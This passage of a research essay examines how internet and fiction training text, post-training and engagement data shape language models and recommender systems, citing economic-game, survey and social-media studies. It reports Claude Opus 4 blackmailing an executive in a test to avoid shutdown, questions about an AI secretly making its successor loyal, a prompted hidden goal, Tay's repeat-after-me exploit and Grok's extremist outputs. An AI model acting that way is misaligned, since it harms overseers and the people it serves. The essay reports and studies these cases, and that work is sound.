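Her explanation is plausible, but post-training could produce the same behavior if it heavily penalized confident mistakes or rewarded apologies. It is also unclear whether complaints dominate the record. Companies publish a lot of cheerful text to sell AI products, and satisfied users may recommend a chatbot even if they never post its answers. To test the explanation, researchers could train two models on text that differed only in its complaints about AI and see which apologized more.

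Fiction is slanted in a different way. A story about an AI system that does its job well has little conflict, so writers tend to imagine systems that rebel. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed such stories for behavior it had seen in tests of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 was monitoring email at an invented company. Claude found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him.

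Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic believed it had found the cause of the blackmail. Anthropic's own wording was a little more careful. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes its researchers as saying that the model "most likely" learned the behavior from science fiction. They proposed training on new stories in which AI systems behave ethically. Silicon Canals later corrected an article that had treated fiction as a proven cause, explaining that this was the researchers' preferred hypothesis. It also noted that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, so their good results may not carry over to other situations.

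Some evidence suggests that models draw on stock ideas about AI. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. This goal is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged it. But because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the result is only evidence of where the details came from. It doesn't show whether the model would deceive anyone unprompted.

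### Testing whether stories about AI matter

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with four models, varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced it with other web text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, equal to about 1% of the total and including news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

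The researchers then described situations to the models and asked what an AI assistant would do. Each question offered one acceptable action and one that was harmful but useful to the AI, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set only.

| Text about AI | Harmful choices, covered situations | Harmful choices, other situations |
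|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that guessed at random would make the harmful choice half the time. The model trained on ordinary text made it 45% of the time, slightly less than chance, so this result doesn't mean that it had learned to expect AI to be evil. Adding bad examples moved it close to chance, but had no effect in situations that the examples hadn't covered. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, because they made the acceptable choice far more likely, even in situations that they hadn't described.

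The filter results support the idea that ordinary writing about AI has a bad influence. The model trained on the remaining text made better choices, even though the filter had removed favorable text as well as hostile text. But Tice and colleagues tested choices about matters such as deception and power, so their results don't show whether complaints about chatbots make a model anxious to please.

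Much of the difference survived post-training. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. But the model trained with bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of bad AI make an assistant worse after post-training. This happened in some versions where the researchers added the bad examples late in training, but not in the main experiment.

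Adding half a billion tokens of good examples at the end of base training reduced harmful choices after post-training to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. Like the experiment with tweets, this suggests that the last texts in training can influence a model far more than their share of the corpus implies. The token-weighted formula omits this effect because it ignores the order of the texts.

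The good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment in the researchers' tests. The researchers trained each main version only once. Also, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The blackmail scenario was closer to such a task, but these models weren't capable enough for tests of that kind.

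### Whether to remove bad text or keep it

The case for removing toxic text is strongest for base models. Li and colleagues' uncorrected model wrote more toxic text after training on 4chan, and Longpre and colleagues' filters reduced toxic output. Developers who release open models also can't assume that their post-training corrections will last, because anyone can download a model and undo some of them. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, a little further training on mathematics weakened these corrections.

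For models that get further training, the evidence mostly favors keeping some bad text and showing the model that it is bad. Models trained on some abusive text were better at recognizing abuse and easier to steer away from it. Training only on the safest text made refusals more fragile, and labeling the text gave the best result. Tice and colleagues also found that removing ordinary text about AI made little further difference once they had added good examples.

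These results don't justify keeping everything in the training text. Removal makes more sense for dangerous knowledge than for rudeness, because a model that has never learned a dangerous technique can't easily be prompted to explain it, but a model can put an insult together from ordinary words. Tice and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering left models ignorant of particular technical subjects, and suggest that it may be wise to remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

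Developers can combine methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed duplicates, personal data and content unsuitable for work before training. They also trained a second model on safety and used it to help teach the final one. They plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm. The public experiments that compare filters with labels used models of 1 billion to 2 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether labels would work as well in the largest commercial models.

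None of these experiments tested what models predict about ordinary people, such as whether strangers would return a lost wallet. Labels wouldn't necessarily correct such predictions if they were wrong, because a label marks a passage as harmful without indicating how often people behave that way.

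## Comparisons of finished models with people

If Palmer and Schneier are right, hostile text should have some effect on the models that people use. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing the models with people in games and surveys, by having the models imitate particular people, and by asking the models to predict what people will do. These methods may give different results, since a model that plays generously could still predict that everyone else will be selfish.

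### Generosity in economic games

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard test of whether players cooperate when they could gain by being selfish. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a version in which each player got three points if both cooperated and one point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got five points and the other got none. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. When people play a single round, they cooperate about 37% of the time, according to research that Affonso cites.

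Early chatbots generally looked more generous than people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) summarizes work by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists another 2024 comparison, in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than a typical person over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but the newer Llama 3 cooperated less.

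More recent models differ so much that an average would describe any of them poorly. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts explained the rules but gave the models no character to play. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the ten-round games.

| Model | All rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
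| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

When people know which round is the last, they typically cooperate in it 10% to 20% of the time, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than that in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less often, although it had cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds.

The overall rates are harder to compare with people's. The human figure of 37% comes from single-round games, whereas the models played ten rounds and so had a reason to build trust. They also played against each other and against simple programs, including one that always defected, which would discourage any sensible player from cooperating. GPT-5.4's overall rate of 48.4% therefore doesn't show that it is more cooperative than people.

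A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A change in the web can't explain why the two companies' models moved in opposite directions. Each company chooses its own pretraining text, which could explain part of the gap, but changes in post-training seem a likelier cause. Size probably contributed too, since GPT-5.4 is much larger than GPT-5 Nano.

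Defecting also needn't reflect hostility. GPT-5 Nano once justified it as the "dominant strategy", the textbook game theory term for the choice that gives the best result whatever the opponent does. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) links selfish play to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In its public goods game, players could contribute to a shared fund that benefited everyone, including those who gave nothing. The reasoning models tended to take the benefit without contributing. Llama-3.3-70B, which wasn't trained to reason this way, contributed 18.71 units on average, about the same as people (18.3).

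Players in that game could also punish or reward one another. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models without reasoning training gave at least twice as many rewards as punishments. If these models had learned a tendency toward conflict from the internet, the game could easily have shown it.

### What models say about themselves

Models look kind more consistently on questionnaires than in games. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models tend to endorse benevolence (concern for the people around them) and universalism (concern for everyone else), and to reject power and achievement. The models included GPT-4, Gemini Pro and several versions of Llama. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models were more inclined to cooperate than people were, and they resembled each other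 more than people do.

However, a model trained to be a helpful assistant will probably describe itself as helpful, whether or not it would share points with a stranger. People flatter themselves too, as Hofmann's participants seem to have done when they reported about three of their own good deeds for every bad one. A model's answers also depend on the prompt. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes research in which researchers reliably measured a chatbot's personality and then deliberately changed it. A high score for benevolence therefore describes the character a model plays under one set of instructions.

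### Whose opinions models give

A model can misrepresent people without making them look either kind or hostile, by giving some people's opinions far more often than others'. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of a group that had chosen it. Their distance measure counts how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to make the two match. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the score is

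similarity = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees. A model that always agrees is at a distance of 0.4 from the group, so its similarity is 0.6, even though it gives the majority's answer. The measure thus gives a lower score to a model that makes a divided group look unanimous.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Santurkar and colleagues found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left. It also describes an international comparison by Durmus and colleagues, in which models' answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking a model to answer from another country's point of view brought its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by using harmful stereotypes.

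Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the amount of text online explains such errors. For each of 21 pairings of country and language, they asked two OpenAI models 94 questions from the World Values Survey in that language and told them to answer as a citizen of that country. GPT-4o made more than five times as many errors in the languages with the fewest websites as in those with the most. A language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in errors for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

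This fits the concern that models know least about communities that write little online, but the measurement is crude. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. On a ten-point scale, an answer one point off was an error when the average was 2, but an answer three points off was not when the average was 8. The researchers also dropped Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate. Mandarin has far more text online than a language such as Shona, so keeping it would probably have weakened the link. Post-training could also explain some of the pattern, because OpenAI did most of it in English.

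The survey asks people whether they trust their neighbors, but Kazemi and colleagues left out such questions because the answers depend on personal experience. Their results therefore can't show whether models make people in any country seem less trusting than they are.

### Digital twins on social media

A digital twin is a model that answers as one particular person, using that person's data. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, made simple twins of 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American presidential election. For each person, they showed six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek a post that the person had answered, and asked for a reply in that person's name. The models got only a score for the person's political leaning in one version, and the person's username, profile text and 30 earlier tweets in the other.

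About 5% of the users' real replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective. Models given only a user's political leaning wrote toxic replies less often than the users. When given the user's earlier tweets, they wrote them more often, and Google's models did so more often than the users.

Nudo and colleagues also compared each generated reply, with toxicity score *t*, to the 30 tweets in the prompt:

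*P*(*t*) = number of the 30 tweets that score *t* or less / 30

A twin that matched a person's usual tone would score above and below 0.5 about equally often. Nearly all the models tended to score above 0.5. Many replies from Google's models had a *P* of 1, so they were at least as toxic as the worst tweet in the prompt.

Most of the models therefore wrote replies that were harsher than their users' usual tweets, but only Google's clearly wrote toxic replies more often than people did. Both can be true because most tweets are mild. If a woman's tweets score between 0.02 and 0.20, a reply that scores 0.18 is harsh for her but far below 0.6. The difference in tone may also be smaller than it looks, because *P* compares a twin's reply with the person's earlier tweets, and the person's own reply to a provocative post might also be harsher than her average tweet.

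The twins also exaggerated politics. When DeepSeek was given only a user's political leaning, its replies for Republican users were recognizably Republican about 45% of the time. When it was given the tweets, this rose to 95%, and the share of neutral replies for users without a clear leaning fell from 71% to 13%. Fewer than 4% of people's own tweets contained a hashtag, but hashtags such as #MAGA appeared 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones.

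Nudo and colleagues blame the way models are trained, not the wording of the prompt. But they used only two prompts. In the one with the tweets, they told the models to take their tone and priorities from the profile and to reply in at most 100 characters. Those instructions alone might make a model write slogans when it imitates a moderate supporter.

The results also fit the earlier arithmetic on rude openings. A few angry tweets in the prompt make an angry author more likely, so the model's reply may draw on other angry people who use the same phrases. If the angriest of those people wrote most of the text, the twin would sound angrier than the person it imitates. A skewed record could distort an imitation in this way, but the study doesn't test this because the researchers didn't vary the training text.

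### Telling the imitations apart

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these from people's replies. When the models had only a description of the user to work from, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

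Examples of the user's own replies and earlier posts made the imitations more convincing, and so did generating 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human. The classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than models about a tenth of its size.

Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, along with features such as word length. Pagan and colleagues don't say whether the models were too toxic or too mild, and Nudo and colleagues' results suggest it could be either, depending on the prompt. The models also differed from people in how much they expressed affection, optimism and other positive feelings. After the improvements, most of these differences shrank, but toxicity became an even more important clue on X and Reddit.

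People are easier to fool than software is. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real Reddit conversations from ones written by models, and Pagan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can pass such a test. A twin can therefore convince a reader while expressing more or less anger than the person would have.

### Imitating people in games

Models can also exaggerate when told to act selfishly or unselfishly in a game. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), people returned about 20%. When told to be unselfish, three of the models returned between 37% and 50%. When told to be selfish, all the models returned much less than people did.

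Without such an instruction, some models imitating people cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models to play 100 rounds as a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, and compared them with people who had played under similar rules. The table shows how often people and three of the models cooperated.

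| Player | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as often with changing partners, who couldn't return a favor or retaliate later. None of the models reproduced this drop. Phi didn't simply cooperate too much, because it cooperated more than people did when partners changed but less than they did when the partner was fixed.

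A serious flaw in the experiment is that the prompt always listed blue, the cooperative choice, before yellow. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore look cooperative, which could explain Qwen's 100% cooperation rate. Affonso avoided this problem by randomizing the labels. Gao and Raffo also seem to have run each model only once per condition, for 100 rounds, so their results are at most a hint that some models portray people as more cooperative than they are.

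### Predicting what people will choose

The best evidence on how well models predict people's choices concerns gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers asked five models from 2024 what a person would choose, and compared the predictions with people's choices and with the simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payout.

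People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at 0.28 and with people's choices at 0.48. With reasoning, the correlations rose to 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Reasoning therefore improved the predictions somewhat, but mostly made them more rational. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's choices.

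People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, the models inferred what someone liked from the set of objects that person had picked. Their inferences closely matched those of human participants, with a correlation of 0.97 for GPT-4o. Both the models and the participants assumed that people choose sensibly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text may contribute to the error. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and news articles before publication, so readers see the finished argument but not the confused thinking that came before it. This would make people look more rational than they are. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test base models or compare different training texts. Step-by-step reasoning also made a difference, which suggests that how a model works towards an answer matters too.

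Other studies have found the same tendency. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* cites research from 2023 in which models predicted how people would answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. In one case, the prediction was that most people would get all ten right. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave economic and psychological tests to several families of models. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers on questions about beliefs, where people tend to be biased. Those tests measured the models' own choices, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models would predict people's choices.

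### Whether models expect people to be selfish

A model can be wrong about how rational people are without being wrong about how kind they are. But if it overestimates how well people calculate, it might also overestimate how often they defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because someone who reasons perfectly and cares only about points will defect. Liu and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, since the gambles affected only the person choosing.

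Ni, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed the question more directly in *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature*. They gave language models an adapted version of a questionnaire that psychologists have long used to measure people's attitudes towards human nature. They report a "systemic lack of trust in humans", which was stronger in more capable models. This is what one would expect from Palmer and Schneier's argument, and it contrasts with models' descriptions of themselves as benevolent.

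However, the questionnaire measures general attitudes, so its questions have no correct answers. A low score shows that a model gave distrustful answers, but those answers are wrong only if people are more trustworthy than the answers imply. More capable models might also have learned that a careful answer to a sweeping question about humanity includes some doubts.

There seem to be no direct tests of whether models overestimate how selfish or hostile people are. Such a test would ask models to predict specific behavior that researchers have already measured, such as what share of people cooperate with a stranger in a one-round game, how much they offer when dividing a sum of money, or how often they insult someone in a recorded discussion. Affonso cites 37 studies of the ultimatum game in different cultures. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects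 the offer, both get nothing. The average offer was 40% of the sum, so a model that predicted 20% would be too cynical.

The forecasts would have to be about people in general, with no username or political profile in the prompt. Otherwise the test would measure how models exaggerate the details they are given. The researchers would also need unpublished results, because a model may have been trained on reports of famous experiments and could repeat their findings.

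### Separating internet text from post-training

Even a perfect test of finished models couldn't show whether an error came from the pretraining data or from post-training. For example, developers train their models to watch for scams and malicious requests, which could make the models' predictions about people more cynical.

A base model and the assistant made from it share the same pretraining, so comparing them can show what post-training changed. Pagan and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama and Mistral were harder to tell from people than the versions tuned to follow instructions. Kang and colleagues compared base models and assistants more systematically, using their seven matched pairs. They measured the probability each model assigned to real human replies, and they also compared whole collections of text, using a score that is high only if a model's replies cover the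 same range as people's. The base models came closer to people and kept more of the variety in how people talk.

Some of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base models only continued a dialogue, while the assistants were also instructed to simulate the user. The base models' replies also sometimes went off topic or no longer fit what a speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues got the best results when the base model wrote several replies and the assistant chose one without changing it.

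Post-training, which follows training on internet text, can also move a model's moral judgments away from people's. Affonso cites experiments in which training on human feedback strengthened a model's omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. The bias reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 among people.

To apply this to forecasts, researchers would put the same questions to both versions of a model and split the error into two parts:

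assistant's forecast − true rate = (base model's forecast − true rate) + (assistant's forecast − base model's forecast)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people return a lost wallet, while the base model predicts 40% and the assistant predicts 75%. Pretraining produced an error of −20 points and post-training added 35, so the assistant's prediction is 15 points too high. Someone who tested only the assistant would conclude that the pretraining text makes people look more honest than they are, when it actually makes them look less honest.

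It is hard to get a fair forecast from a base model because its answer depends heavily on how the prompt begins. The model might predict a low rate if the question opens like a crime report and a higher one if it opens like the results section of a psychology paper. Researchers would need to try many openings and report how much the answers varied. They would also need to use open models, since the companies behind the leading chatbots don't generally release the base versions.

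A base model's error would still not prove that online hostility caused it. The corpus also contains novels, news reports and AI-written pages, any of which could make people seem worse or better than they are. To isolate the effect of comment threads, researchers would have to train several base models on corpora that differ only in how many threads they contain, then ask each model how many lost wallets people return. Li and colleagues trained models this way to test the effect of 4chan posts.

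## Deployed systems that learned from online behaviour

The systems that choose what people see on social platforms learn the most directly from online behaviour. They train on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. They predict how likely a user is to react to each post, then put the posts with the highest predictions near the top of that user's feed.

Engagement logs include people missing from the written record, because people who never post still click and scroll. But the logs could still misrepresent what those people want, and a ranking system would immediately use that mistaken information to choose what to show them next.

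### Clicks as a record of impulse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms are mistaken to assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. They give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

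Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. After each post, there is a probability *p* that system 1 found it appealing, in which case the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. There is also a probability *q* after each post that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but each one still takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere. If a wanted post is worth *v* on average and the time it takes is worth *W*, the averages for a visit are:

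posts viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = *v* / (1 − *q*) − *W* × posts viewed

The first term in the upper line is the number of posts the person wanted on reflection (system 2), and the second is the number that impulse adds afterwards. In this invented example, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Version of the platform | *q* | *p* | Posts wanted | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
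| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting posts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| More worthwhile posts | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Extremely tempting posts | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 14 | −4 |

People view nine posts per visit whether the platform makes its posts more tempting or more worthwhile, but they benefit nine times as much when the posts are more worthwhile. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two changes. If posts became extremely tempting, users who expected visits to leave them worse off would stop visiting. Engagement could therefore rise steadily and then collapse, which may be why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

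The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so its mistake doesn't depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues also don't claim that all engagement is harmful, since someone may read to the end of a long article because it is good. But the model doesn't show how often impulse controls real users, and it assumes that system 2's wishes are the person's actual preferences. Suler's point about restraint applies here too, because someone who enjoys gossip and wishes she read more history has both desires. Experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite support the argument better, because people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

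### Snap decisions and prejudice

If clicks record impulse, they may also make people look more prejudiced than they are. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*. Psychological research had shown that people tend to be more prejudiced in snap decisions than in slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should overestimate the prejudice its users would endorse on reflection. In their laboratory experiment, more automatic behavior did seem to produce more biased algorithms.

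The researchers then audited two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked posts in the News Feed, where people react to friends' posts quickly. The other suggested new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. The News Feed favored posts by friends from the user's own group. For example, it was less likely to show white Americans posts by their Black friends. The researchers found no bias in the friend suggestions.

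The audits found the predicted pattern, but they can't establish its cause on their own. Ranking posts and suggesting friends are different tasks that use different data, and Facebook may have checked one system for bias more carefully than the other. The laboratory experiment is better evidence that speed matters, while the audits show that the expected kind of bias existed on a huge platform. Together they suggest that a record of people's behavior can make them look worse than they wish to be, even if nobody has written anything hostile.

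### What users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The engagement ranking amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said that such tweets made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

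People wrote the tweets in both feeds, so the extra hostility came from the ranking, as the funhouse mirror account predicts. A crawler that ignored the ranking would not pick up that extra hostility.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues explored this, the feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side, but it may also have contained more tweets that supported the user's opinions. Such a feed could make opponents look less hateful while making their views look rarer than they are.

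A more basic problem with stated preferences is that people describe themselves generously. Graduates who overstate their donations in a survey may also overstate their appetite for calm debate. Someone who says she wants fewer angry tweets might be reporting a considered wish or giving the answer that sounds mature. Her clicks don't show which, because she could be clicking on impulse. One way to address this is to change what people see and measure how they feel later, as researchers did when they paid people on X to unfollow partisan accounts.

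In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company explained that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Learning from online behavior therefore probably helped make the model too pleasant. What a system learns depends heavily on which behavior its developer records, since a furious reply counts as engagement on a social platform but an annoyed user gives a chatbot a thumbs-down.

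### Tay and the users who attacked it

Tay is the best-known chatbot to have turned hostile after contact with the public. Microsoft designed it to talk like a young American and learn from its conversations, and released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

Microsoft said it had built its chatbot Tay from filtered public data. Its staff, including improvisational comedians, had also written part of Tay's content, and Tay took in what users said to it. Its hostility came largely from deliberate provocation. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Many of the offensive posts repeated users' own words, because users had found that Tay would echo a sentence if they told it to repeat after them.

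Repetition of this kind requires no learning. Microsoft didn't publish a technical account that separated what Tay repeated from what it had learned, so nobody outside the company can say how much its users changed it. Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China without a similar scandal. Tay's users may therefore have mattered as well as its design, although China's strict censorship could also explain the difference. Tay's attackers weren't representative of Twitter's users, since they had sought out the chatbot to corrupt it.

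### A model trained on 4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made a model whose hostility clearly came from its training text. He took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism. He then let the model post on the same board. It wrote about 15,000 messages in a day, while users argued over who or what was behind them.

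The model fluently reproduced the board's slurs and conspiracy theories without anyone tricking it or instructing it to be offensive. Kilcher's provocation was to choose this corpus and release the model among people who didn't know they were talking to software. He called it "the worst AI ever" in the title of his video.

Kilcher's model is much clearer evidence about the effects of training text than Tay, because GPT-J can be roughly compared before and after the extra training. The comparison confirms Li and colleagues' finding that an uncorrected model trained on 4chan writes more toxic text. But all of the final training text came from 4chan, and Kilcher added no later training to make the model polite. Commercial developers don't rely on 4chan alone for final training, and they do train their models to be polite. The model therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a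 few hostile threads are scattered through a corpus of ordinary web pages.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok was a polished commercial product, so the case seems to show that hostile material can reach a chatbot's output despite extensive post-training.

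Four days later, xAI apologized and gave a different explanation. It blamed a change to the code that prepared Grok's replies, which was separate from the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the prompt had included obsolete instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. According to xAI, Grok then followed the lead of earlier posts in a thread even when they were extremist. The company removed the instructions.

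In xAI's explanation, the instructions made Grok copy the posts around it, and X users supplied the extremist text at the time of the reply, some of them on purpose. Once the first offensive posts had spread, people competed to get worse ones from Grok. This explanation does not require any change in how hostile the training data was.

Grok's training text is still relevant. In the formula that weighs a model's possible speakers, the instructions and the thread are both part of the context, and together they made an extremist speaker much more likely. But a model can imitate such a speaker well only if it has learned how one writes. Grok had presumably learned this from its corpus, as most large models have, and the instructions explain why it started writing that way that week.

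xAI also had an interest in this explanation, because blaming a few lines of obsolete instructions was less damaging than blaming the model itself, especially as the company was launching a new version of Grok that week. The timing supports this explanation, since the behavior began and ended with the change, but only xAI could test it by rerunning the same model with and without the instructions.

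### Chirper, where the users are language models

On some platforms, AI agents talk mainly to one another. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as writing a post or following another account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzes 7 million English posts made by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024 on Chirper.ai, a site resembling X. A person usually writes a short description of each agent's personality, and the agent then acts without further help.

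About 31% of the agents on Chirper (9,813) wrote at least one post that scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. The average agent had written more than 200 posts, so if each of these agents wrote only one toxic post, 0.14% of all posts would be toxic. The 31% figure therefore doesn't show that Chirper is a hostile place.

For the comparison with people, Hashemi and Macy used the assortativity coefficient to measure how toxic accounts connect to one another. It is 0 when accounts follow each other regardless of type and 1 when accounts follow only their own type.

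| Accounts counted as toxic | Chirper | People discussing news | People discussing midterm elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

Toxic agents clustered together less than toxic people do. But moderately toxic agents wrote most of the toxic posts, much as occasional abusers did on Reddit.

Many of the toxic posts were about humans, and one hashtag called for killing all humans. Posts about humans contained less joy and slightly more anger than the average post, but also more optimism. These posts look much like the stories about rebellious AI that Tice and colleagues studied. However, Hashemi and Macy didn't vary the training text, and the people who wrote the agents' descriptions may have wanted rebellious characters.

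Agents also seem to have influenced one another. Over time, their posts resembled their original descriptions less, and agents who followed each other became more alike, even among the 4,805 that had no description. The models had therefore not determined the agents' behavior in advance, although shared news topics could also make agents who followed each other more alike.

The researchers asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again, and told half of them to consider its possible harm first. Those agents were 43% less willing to share it than the others. The experiment measured what agents said they would do, not what they went on to post. The training text was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

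### How much harmful content Moltbook contains

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modeled on Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026, and drew worldwide attention when agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and labeled 18.28% of them harmful. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected posts and comments over 40 days and classified about 2.5 million of them by how closely their meaning matched human-labeled examples.

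| Label | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, such as insults or hate speech | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative, such as fear appeals or demands for obedience | 12.9% | 17.3% |
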